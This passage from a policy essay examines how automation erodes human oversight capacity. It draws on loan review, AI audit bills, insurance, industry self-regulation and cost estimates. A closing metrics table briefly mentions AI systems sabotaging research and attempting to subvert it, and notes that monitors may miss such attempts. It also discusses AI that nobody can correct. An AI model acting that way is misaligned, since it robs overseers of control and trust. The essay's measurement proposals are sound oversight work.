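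Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Department of Commerce could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Gujarat's plants had created such a market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill did not include everything the company would like to see become law. The company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

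| System | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Check on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Certificate; little reading of reports |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings |
| American company audits | Company's independent directors | Company | Public inspection of selected audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | License; new assessments if the government orders them |
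| Anthropic's draft | Developer | Developer | Registration |

Critics have concentrated on licensing, but Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they misreported almost a third of readings. Under both American bills, the developer would still choose its reviewer. This choice may matter more in AI than in accounting, because only a handful of companies are large enough for the strictest tier. A verifier with two clients would lose about half its income if one left.

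Licensing can also keep out new evaluators with better methods. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem aware of this. According to their *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the GAO would report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. The bill's text would also require these reports to cover barriers to entry and whether there are enough verifiers to meet demand.

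All of these proposals concern catastrophic risks, which the FRONTIER Act defines as incidents that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A lender whose scoring model wrongly rejects 500 applicants would not have to hire an auditor under the Act.

### Insurers as buyers of review

An insurer has a better reason than the lender to buy careful review, because it pays when review fails. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Catalini and colleagues want laws that make firms liable for rare, large losses from AI, which would give AI insurers a similar reason to inspect.

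Compulsory insurance could solve the bankruptcy problem described earlier, in which a lender with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,300 drops review because it could pay only 500. If the law makes the lender insure the full 1,300, a fair premium is 13 without review and close to zero with reviewers who prevent the loss. The reviewers cost 10, so the lender saves money by keeping them. The insurer, which bears the loss, can also choose and send its own auditor to check whether the reviewers read the files.

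Insurance covers only harm that someone can claim for. If the lender is legally responsible for 4 of the 13 units of expected harm, its insurer will spend no more than 4 units on prevention. An insurer has even less reason to pay for training reviewers whom the whole industry will need in ten years.

Insurers may also refuse to cover risks that many clients share. Suppose an insurer covers 100 lenders, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing 1,300. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about one claim a year. If all the lenders use the same model and fail together, it has a 1 percent chance a year of owing 130,000. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. But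 in 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, raised $15 million to combine a safety standard, audits and insurance for AI agents.

### New capacity or the same people

A market can pay for more review without increasing the number of people who can do it. If an audit firm hires ten of the forty reviewers whom the lender dismissed and gives them files from several lenders, it preserves skills that would otherwise have faded. If it hires ten from a lender that still reviews its own loans, and that lender does not replace them, it has mostly moved existing capacity. The move can still be worthwhile if those ten catch more errors or can object more freely in their new jobs.

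Evaluating the largest AI developers may take few people. Suppose five companies fall into the strictest tier, and each assessment takes ten experts three months. Assessing each company twice a year would take 25 full-time experts, and three times a year would take about 38. But Illinois has allowed only eighteen months between passing its law and requiring the first audits. That is too little time to train many new experts, so auditors will have to recruit them from AI companies, universities, existing evaluators and government, and regulators could lose some of their own staff.

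Over time, audit firms could add to the supply. Accounting firms have long trained large numbers of graduates, many of whom later take their skills to other companies. The firms could afford this partly because clients paid for the routine work that trainees did. Software now threatens that arrangement at audit firms, as it does at lenders.

Like their clients, audit firms are tempted to replace people with AI. A client that cannot tell careful review from careless review probably cannot tell how much of the review a person did. If four audit firms serve 100 lenders and all use the same checking software, a type of forgery that the software misses can get past the auditors at every lender. Repeat checks would reveal the problem only if the people doing them worked without that software.

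Auditors may not share what they learn, either. A specialist that discovers a new type of forged payslip at one lender has a commercial reason to tell only its other clients, and its contract may forbid even that. Public inspectors of company audits balance confidentiality and disclosure by keeping their criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for a year, then publishing any that the firm has not fixed. A banking regulator that pools forgeries from lenders could require auditors, as a condition of their license, to report new ones without naming the lender.

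## Applying the rules of successful commons to shared expertise

Banks that all need experienced credit reviewers could also maintain the supply together. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) described groups that had looked after pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations under rules they made themselves. Their success contradicted Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument, which Ostrom notes in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, that people who share a resource are trapped into overusing it and that outsiders must impose a solution. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let nobody send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A village official fined rule-breakers and kept half of each fine.

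After finding no specific rules that worked everywhere, Ostrom identified eight general principles that most of the long-lived arrangements followed. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* reports that these principles are usually missing where shared management has failed. This correlation doesn't show that the principles cause success, since groups whose members already trust each other may find it easier both to adopt such rules and to protect the resource.

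### Twenty banks and one pool of reviewers

Suppose twenty banks of equal size together make 2 million loans a year and employ 400 experienced reviewers, 20 of whom retire each year. Training a replacement takes eight years and costs $200,000. Over a career, the replacement is worth $300,000 after wages to the banks that employ them.

If reviewers change jobs so often that each bank gets an equal share of this value, a bank that trains one reviewer spends $200,000 to gain $15,000. If every bank trains one reviewer a year, each has a net gain of $100,000. But a bank that stops training while the other nineteen continue gains $285,000 and spends nothing. Real banks keep more of the people they train, and a bank that expected to keep over two-thirds of the value would train reviewers even without an agreement.

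The table applies Ostrom's principles to the twenty banks.

| Principle | Possible rule for the banks |
|---|---|
| Make clear who may use the resource and what it includes | Members are the twenty banks; the pool is everyone who passes a yearly test on files with planted errors |
| Fit the rules to local conditions, and match what members give to what they get | For every 100,000 loans a year, a bank trains one reviewer a year or pays $200,000 to a bank that trains an extra one |
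| Let the people affected help change the rules | Banks and reviewers vote on changes |
| Have members, or people who answer to them, do the monitoring | Reviewers on loan from other banks visit every two years, reread a sample of files and test the trainees |
| Start with small penalties and increase them | A private warning, then a poor grade shown to the other chief executives, then a fine, then suspension |
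| Settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Three people from uninvolved banks decide within a month |
| Get outside authorities to respect the group's right to make rules | The banking regulator recognizes the scheme, and the competition authority approves it |
| Organize large systems in layers | Each bank supervises its trainees, regional groups run courses, and a national body sets the test |

A bank overuses the pool if it relies on experienced reviewers without training its share of new ones. A rule like Törbel's might forbid a bank from hiring more reviewers from other members than it has trained. That would stop reviewers from moving to better-paid jobs, and agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff are generally illegal in the United States. If contributions were based on the number of reviewers a bank employs, a bank could pay less by dismissing some. Basing contributions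 on loans avoids both problems.

Monitoring would take little staff time. If four reviewers spend two weeks on each visit and ten banks get a visit each year, the visits take 80 weeks of work, less than two full-time reviewers out of 400 do in a year. The visiting reviewers would also learn how other banks work.

### Where the comparison fails

People in a fishing village notice when catches fall, but the number of experienced reviewers starts to fall only years after training stops, as in the earlier example of halved junior hiring. Monitors therefore have to count trainees and test skills.

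The boundary of the group is also unclear. Online lenders, audit firms, AI companies and the regulator can hire reviewers from the pool without training any. If five reviewers a year leave for such employers, the banks have to train 25 people a year instead of 20 to keep the pool the same size.

AI suppliers are outside the group too, although their products largely determine how much practice reviewers get. For example, a supplier decides whether its software can hide its recommendation until the reviewer has decided. Twenty banks could ask for this feature together, but joint purchasing may need the competition authority's approval.

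The most serious difference is that many of the people harmed don't belong to the group that makes the rules. Villagers who ruin their pasture lose their own grazing. Suppose that, of the 9 units of harm the lender in the opening example left to others, 3 fall on other banks and 6 on borrowers and investors. Banks that cooperated perfectly would count only those 3 and the lender's own 4 against the 10 it saves, so they would agree to drop the review even though the total harm is 13. Shared governance can stop banks from harming each other, but it gives them no reason to protect borrowers and investors.

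### When the danger is giving too little

*Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), edited by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, extended this approach to shared information. An online archive of research papers, for example, fails if scholars don't deposit their work.

A shared library of forged payslips would have the same problem. Suppose documenting a new forgery costs a bank $500 and each of the other nineteen banks gains $200 from seeing it. The entry is worth $3,800 to them and nothing to the bank that wrote it, which already knows about the forgery. One solution is reciprocity, where each bank can see only the kinds of data it contributes. British lenders already share borrowers' payment records this way.

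Enforcing reciprocity by keeping a bank out of the library exposes its customers to frauds that other banks know about. It also saves nothing for the other banks, whereas keeping a boat out of a fishery leaves more fish for the other boats. It is therefore better to fine a bank that contributes too little, and to cut off its access only as a last resort.

Kallel and El Louadi propose adapting Ostrom's principles to knowledge by setting clear standards for what counts as a validated contribution and giving contributors recognition that grows with what they add. They point out that a country can build such institutions alone, but would find it much harder to limit AI's precision alone.

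### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry has run a scheme similar to the banks' since 1979. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards above the legal minimum and inspect its members' plants. INPO's founding chairman explained the motive by saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," as quoted in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008).

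The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drilling. Inspection teams had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were borrowed from other operators for that inspection. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5 and revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in private. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade immediately. Plants with better grades paid lower insurance premiums, and the industry's insurer expected owners to belong to INPO or show they had equivalent oversight.

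In its section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, which comes to a little over $1 million per reactor. It has about 305 permanent employees and expected to borrow 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. The inspections also train the borrowed staff, who take what they learn back to their own plants.

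INPO also deals with members who contribute too little. Operators must report significant events, sometimes within six business days, and act on INPO's most important recommendations. Inspectors later check whether they have done so. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to improve. If an operator fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO must make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out.

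INPO showed its influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation have fallen a great deal since the 1980s. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped, but federal regulation also changed after the Three Mile Island accident, so INPO's effect is hard to isolate. The commission also noted a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists that some inspections were not rigorous enough and that industry funding might create a conflict of interest.

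INPO had several advantages that banks would lack. Its few members operated at fixed sites, and regulation limited competition between them. An accident at one plant could threaten the whole industry, while customers of nineteen banks may never hear that the twentieth has stopped reading its loan files. INPO keeps its detailed findings confidential so that staff will speak frankly. That would be a serious drawback in lending, where borrowers and investors need to know which banks still check their loans.

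### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies adopted a similar program, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to follow more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and faced no outside inspection. The association could expel members but had not expelled any for breaking the code when King and Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

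King and Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the program began, members did not improve faster than non-members. Some estimates suggest they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that it might have made without the program.

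The program seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different method gave an estimate of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The contrast makes sense if members mainly protect what they share. An explosion damages the plant's owner and the reputation of the whole industry, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after Responsible Care began. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think without solving the underlying problem. An association of banks could do the same by advertising loans as "human-reviewed"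 when a person had barely looked at them.

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists outside checks among the features of more successful programs, but their effect may depend on what the checkers examine. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents, possibly because the certifiers mainly examined companies' management systems. Visitors who checked only whether a bank had a review procedure would probably have just as little effect, so they should reread actual files.

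### Paying for doctors' training and requiring pilots to practice

The United States treats training doctors as partly a public responsibility. Medicare, the federal health program for older people, has helped hospitals pay for residencies since it began in 1965, and now spends well over $10 billion a year on them. Payments depend mainly on the number of residents and the share of the hospital's patients on Medicare, and hardly at all on how well the hospital teaches.

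In 1997 Congress limited the number of residents Medicare would support at most existing teaching hospitals, generally to the number they had in 1996. The limits also preserved that year's geographical distribution, with many positions in the Northeast and fewer in regions whose populations later grew quickly. Many hospitals have trained residents beyond their limits at their own expense, so they find at least some training worthwhile without the extra subsidy. Chandra, Khullar and Wilensky argued in 2014 that residents largely pay for their own training by accepting low wages. If so, much of the subsidy just supports hospitals. The argument applies less well to junior loan reviewers if software has taken over the routine work that used to pay for their training.

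Aviation regulators instead require practice. Since March 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand in difficult situations, such as when the airspeed reading is unreliable. Because every airline must provide this training, none loses business to a rival that skips it. Earlier evidence suggested that pilots' thinking skills fade faster than their hand-flying, so the rule may not cover all the skills most at risk. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2016 that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much extra practice pilots need.

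### Taxes, levies, staffing rules and public provision

Governments could also act without relying on the banks to cooperate. The table compares the main options.

| Approach | Information needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Each bank's training and the quality of its reviews | Members ignore harm to outsiders or avoid punishing each other |
| Tax on unreviewed automation | The harm to others from each unreviewed decision | Banks pay people to approve files without reading them |
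| Training levy | Each bank's loans or payroll, and what counts as training | Banks relabel training they already provide |
| Minimum staffing | How many reviewers are enough | Reviewers are present but have little to do or catch little |
| Direct public provision | How many reviewers society needs, and where | Budgets fall, or public pay is too low to keep good people |

Unlike shared governance, a tax can make a bank take account of harm to outsiders. In the opening example, a tax of 9 on unreviewed lending would have the same effect as full liability, and the lender would keep its reviewers. But if the government underestimated the harm to others and set the tax at 5, the lender would pay it and drop review. If the tax were 9 but the harm to others were only 5, the lender would spend 10 on a review that prevents a total harm of only 9.

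Defining an unreviewed decision is even harder. A bank could avoid the tax by having one employee approve 500 files a day. Legal duties of human oversight have the same weakness. A tax on errors that inspectors find in a random sample of files would be harder to avoid, and it would leave the bank free to choose between people and better software.

A training levy needs less information. In the example, training 20 reviewers a year costs $4 million, or $2 a loan. The government could collect the $2 from every lender, including online lenders outside the banks' agreement, and pay $200,000 for each trainee who passes an independent test.

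Paying only for results matters because employers adapt to levies. Since 2017 Britain has charged large employers 0.5 percent of their payroll above £3 million and let them spend the money on apprenticeships. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 to 376,000 in the first full year. Many employers moved toward longer, more advanced courses, and some used the money for existing managers' business degrees. Some of those courses may have been better than what they replaced, but the levy did little to help beginners.

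Minimum staffing rules are easy to check. California set minimum numbers of nurses for hospital wards in 2004, and hospitals hired more nurses, but the evidence on whether patients benefited is mixed. Aiken and colleagues estimated in 2010 that similar staffing in two other states would have prevented many deaths after surgery, while a 2012 study by Cook, Gaynor and colleagues found no clear improvement in patient safety. A fixed minimum number of loan reviewers would also become outdated as software improved. It may still be safer than a tax if losing the last few experts would do far more damage than losing the first few. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that fixing a quantity tends to work better than fixing a price when damage rises steeply in this way.

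Government-employed reviewers can protect people who have no influence over the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and a banking regulator could employ people to read loan files. But unless the regulator trained these reviewers itself, they would usually have to learn the trade at a bank first. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations matched industry salaries and so avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

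A combination looks more promising than any one approach. The law could make every lender pay the levy, the banks could run the training and visit each other, and the regulator could reread files for errors that harm outsiders. INPO and the NRC already divide their work in a broadly similar way.

Trainees would still need loan files to learn from. If 20 started each year and trained for eight years, the banks would have 160 trainees at a time. For each trainee to judge 1,000 new files a year before seeing the software's answer, the banks would have to set aside 160,000 of their 2 million applications, or 8 percent.

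## How large the external costs could be

Nobody has produced an accepted estimate of what society loses when automation reduces oversight capacity. Ide's estimate, described earlier, covers lost growth rather than uncorrected errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists incident costs that third parties bear as a separate item to measure, but gives no figure. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, multiply the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the size of the harm. They leave measuring these three quantities to later work.

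A rough calculation can still show which unknowns matter most:

yearly external cost = rise in the yearly probability of an uncorrected failure × total loss from the failure × share of the loss that others bear − yearly benefits of automation to others

The table assumes that others bear 90 percent of the loss and leaves out the benefits for now.

| Rise in yearly probability | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
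|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | $9 million | $90 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.9 billion | $9 billion |
| 1 percentage point | $9 billion | $90 billion |

The probability matters most because it is the least known. Halving the share that others bear only halves the result, and most estimates of what the 2007–09 crisis cost the United States are within a factor of about three of each other. But the rise in probability could be a percentage point, a thousandth of a point, or negative.

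Historical data are unlikely to show whether automated lending makes banking crises more common. The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010) puts the chance of a banking crisis in any given country at 4 to 5 percent a year. Suppose researchers compared 100 countries whose lenders had automated with 100 whose lenders had not. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 4.5 to 5.5 percent, they would need about 75 years of data, even if crises struck each country independently. For a rise of 0.1 percentage points, they would need almost 7,000 years.

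The Committee had a similar problem when it tried to value stricter rules on bank capital. It estimated that cutting the yearly probability of a crisis by one percentage point is worth 0.2 percent of output a year if a crisis does only temporary damage, and 0.6 percent if some of the damage is permanent. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the United States, that is $60 billion or $180 billion a year. But the Committee called it "particularly difficult" to estimate how much its rules would change the probability. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital* reports that, in the Committee's calibration, raising capital from 7 to 15 percent cuts the yearly probability from 4.6 to 0.3 percent. The Committee could at least use historical data on banks' capital, whereas nobody has comparable data on reviewers' skill.

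### What past failures cost and who paid

Past failures are the best guide to how large the loss could be and who would bear it. *How bad was it?*, a Dallas Fed paper, estimates that the 2007–09 crisis cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion in lost output, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) gives a range from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion.

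The figure also depends on which losses count. Haldane (2010, *The $100 billion question*) calculated what banks would have to pay each year to cover the cost of a crisis that comes every 20 years. American banks would owe less than $5 billion a year if they repaid only the roughly $100 billion that the bailouts were then expected to cost American taxpayers. Making up for all the lost output would require banks worldwide to pay more than $1.5 trillion a year, which exceeded the total market value of the largest global banks.

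For failures at a single company, it is easier to separate the firm's losses from everyone else's.

| Failure | Loss the firm bore | Loss others bore | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's trading software, 2012 | $440 million | Little or none | Near 0% |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | $19.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 13% |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $0.18 billion | $5.4 billion | 97% |

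Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed software that accidentally reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped the software. The loss nearly used up the firm's capital, but traders on the other side of its orders presumably gained much of the money.

Boeing expected the MAX crisis to cost it at least $18.6 billion, the journalist David Gelles reported in early 2020. That included $8.3 billion to compensate airlines, so Boeing itself bore much of the harm to outsiders. The estimate included a $100 million fund for victims but not lawsuits by their families, according to CBS News. The Daily World's *Boeing suffers huge $11.9 billion loss in 2020* reports that a later settlement with the Department of Justice set aside another $500 million for the families. American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, the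 346 deaths are a loss of about $3.5 billion, of which the two funds covered $0.6 billion. Private settlements would lower the share of the harm that others bore, and uncompensated losses to suppliers and passengers would raise it.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The table's figure for others' losses comes from *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix. It covers only direct losses at America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, and so leaves out losses to smaller companies and the public. Parametrix expected insurance to pay for at most 10 to 20 percent of these losses. CrowdStrike reported net costs of $60 million in one financial year and $118 million in the next, not counting any sales it lost.

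Courts could still change who pays. Delta Air Lines says it lost $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike put its liability below $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). A judge has let Delta try to prove gross negligence, and Delta's passengers are pursuing claims against the airline (Caulder, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

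The 90 percent share in the calculation is therefore only one possibility. Boeing had a few large customers who could demand compensation, which may explain why it bore a much larger share of the loss than CrowdStrike did.

The calculation also works poorly for slow failures. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them over shortfalls that existed only in the records of faulty accounting software. By 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation, so taxpayers bore much of the financial cost. The failure spanned many years, and the courts, which should have been a check, kept accepting the software's figures.

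### How much of the loss weak oversight explains

Most large failures have several causes, and their shares of the blame do not add up to 100 percent. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes three faults that together caused the crash. An automated checker was built to check 21 pieces of data, but the program received only 20; the program could read past the end of its data; and no test covered that situation. If fixing any one of these faults would have prevented the crash, each accounts for the whole $5.4 billion loss.

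Delta claims that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the problem, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). If so, the missing check required few resources and no rare skill. The outage would then show how much damage a missing check can cause, but not what society loses when experienced reviewers disappear.

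Automated underwriting looked the least harmful of the likely causes of the 2008 crisis, so it would also be wrong to count the full $6 trillion to $14 trillion as a cost of lost oversight. In the MAX case, the regulator relied on the company's own engineers, not on software. None of these failures clearly happened because a firm had replaced its reviewers, so they provide little evidence of how much doing so raises the probability of failure.

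### Other ways to estimate the cost

Three other methods avoid relying on past disasters, but each measures something slightly different from the external cost.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in past failures | Size of the loss and who bore it | How much automation raises the probability |
| Cost of keeping reserve capacity | Price of keeping skills in practice | Whether the reserve would prevent a failure |
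| Spending on audit and supervision | What firms and governments already pay | Value of checks that nobody pays for |
| Measures of systemic risk | How far trouble at one firm goes with trouble elsewhere | Causes, and risks that investors have not noticed |

Reserve capacity is the easiest to price. Suppose the United States spent $100,000 a year on each of 100,000 experienced reviewers, across all industries, to keep them in practice. This would cost $10 billion a year, and it would be worth paying if it lowered the yearly probability of a $10 trillion failure by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government would only have to judge whether the reduction exceeded that threshold, which is easier than estimating its size.

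Published work on reserves offers few actual prices. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) recommends regular reviews and drills with AI switched off, which firms could fund from what AI saves them, but does not say what the drills would cost. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a procedure for deciding which jobs a bank should automate. It scores each job from 0 to 1 on four risks, including the loss of knowledge that people cannot write down. That score is

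0.4 × (1 − how fully people can write the job down) + 0.3 × how irreversible the loss is + 0.3 × how critical the job is

A job that rates 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 on these scales scores 0.77, which is above the limit of 0.70, so the bank keeps a person in it. The researchers chose the weights by internal consensus, and nobody can convert such a score into dollars. The only price they give is €200,000, the cost of restoring human review after automating an invented British loan-approval job.

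Spending on audit and supervision is a poor guide to the value of oversight. If oversight is a public good, governments and firms will tend to spend less on it than it is worth, and some of what they do spend goes on paperwork that catches no problems. Kelly reports in *Cost of Financial Crisis Tops $22 Trillion* that federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on implementing the Dodd-Frank Act by early 2013, and GAO found no comprehensive data on what the law cost financial firms. The agencies' work paid for itself if it lowered the probability of a $10 trillion crisis by about 0.01 percentage points for a single year.

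Banking economists have developed measures of how much one firm adds to the risk of the whole system. One of these, CoVaR, devised by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, starts from the loss that the financial system exceeds only in its worst 1 percent of weeks. If that loss is $200 billion when a bank is in its normal state and $230 billion when it is in distress, the bank's contribution is $30 billion.

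Regulators can calculate CoVaR from market prices, but it measures how banks' losses move together, not whether one bank caused another's trouble. It would also miss a fault in a scoring model used by twenty lenders if investors didn't know about it. Haldane instead estimated how much expected government support lowers banks' borrowing costs. For the five largest banks in a global sample, the saving averaged just under $60 billion a year from 2007 to 2009. This is a rough price for the risk that taxpayers carry, whatever causes a bank to fail.

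### Why the cost could be small or negative

Software that makes fewer errors could make up for the loss of reviewers, who caught 24 percent of errors in the earlier example. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of making a disastrous decision each year. If reviewers catch 24 percent of those decisions too, the chance that one goes through is 0.76 percent. If software makes such decisions half as often and nobody reviews them, the chance falls to 0.5 percent. Automation therefore lowers the risk whenever it cuts serious errors by a larger share than reviewers used to catch.

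Improving software may be a better investment than adding oversight. In an illustration based on Knight Capital, Srivastava and Sah calculate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and more thorough testing before release to $45 million. This evidence is weak because they infer a 98 percent chance of failure from one actual loss and assume how well each remedy would work.

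Even if the risk rises, the benefits to others may outweigh it. An external cost of $0.9 billion a year is $7.50 for each of about 120 million American households, and faster and cheaper loans could easily be worth more than that. A cost of $90 billion a year is $750 per household, which would take much larger benefits to offset.

Automation can also make oversight easier, partly by leaving complete records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that companies can monitor AI systems continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time on oversight, though they might use it to build more capable systems instead.

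Finally, lost skills may be recoverable. If an industry can train new reviewers in eight years, it bears the extra risk only until they are ready.

### Why the cost could be very large

Some losses may be permanent. If every experienced reviewer retires before anyone notices the shortage, there may be nobody left to train new ones. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues treat the loss of unwritten knowledge as effectively irreversible, though they believe an organization can restore manual backups at a high cost. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, an external cost of $0.9 billion a year is worth about $6 billion today if it lasts eight years and $30 billion if it lasts forever. Irreversibility therefore multiplies the cost in this example by about five, which is a large effect but much smaller than the uncertainty about the probability.

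Failures could also happen together. Suppose ten industries each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year whether the industries fail separately or together. But if they fail together, they may compete for the same few experts to repair the damage. If this tripled the total loss, the expected loss would rise to $30 billion a year. People also dislike large risks, and the Basel Committee notes that a risk-averse society would pay more than the expected loss to insure itself against a banking crisis.

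The largest figures come from the possibility that advanced AI systems will act in ways that nobody can correct. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the usual $10 million value for preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per person. In his model, the best ratio of spending on safety to spending on consumption is the product of three numbers:

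effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life, in years of consumption

Jones suggests that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its size. With a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of output a year, even if future generations are given no weight. In others, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount is zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even at a risk of about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk.

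These papers put a value on the whole risk from advanced AI. Nobody knows how much of that risk comes from lost oversight capacity, but even a tiny part would matter. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. If losing oversight capacity raised the yearly probability of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one in 100,000, the cost to Americans alone would be $34 billion a year. If it raised the probability by one in a million, the cost would be $3.4 billion a year, and no available data could be used to distinguish between these two increases. The $10 million figure is based on what people pay to avoid small personal risks, so it may be a poor guide to the value of preventing extinction.

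### Measurements that would narrow the range

The probability of a failure will remain uncertain, but researchers can measure some of the steps that lead to one. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies that automate their own research. Several track the gap between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets.

| Metric | What it helps measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
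| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of human review | Oversight gap | Some defects never come to light |
| Share of deliberate sabotage caught in tests | Oversight capacity | Tests may differ from real work |
| Time researchers spend checking | Oversight achieved | Time is a poor measure of quality |
| Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Oversight needed | Monitors may miss attempts |
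| Actions AI systems may take without approval | Oversight needed | Companies must agree on which actions to list |

The defect figures would be the most useful here, because little data currently exists on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Suppose an AI company makes a million AI-written changes to its software each year. It randomly assigns some low-risk changes to human review and releases others without it. It finds that defects reach users in 20 of every 10,000 reviewed changes and 50 of every 10,000 unreviewed ones. If the same rates held for all its changes, dropping review would let through an extra 3,000 defects a year.

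The company would still need to know how often a defect turns into a disaster. If one in a million does, dropping review raises the yearly probability of disaster by 0.3 percentage points. If one in 100 million does, it rises by only 0.003 points. Grading every defect by severity would help, because a company that sees many near-disasters has reason to believe the higher rate. Srivastava and Sah suggest measuring how quickly people can detect a failure and shut the system down, which affects how many defects do serious harm.

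Chan and colleagues recommend several metrics that companies can use to measure oversight. Tracking defects takes the most effort, so lists of what AI systems may do without approval and records of how researchers spend their time are easier places to start. Companies may not want to publish evidence that their reviews are failing, so they suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially and perhaps release only industry totals.

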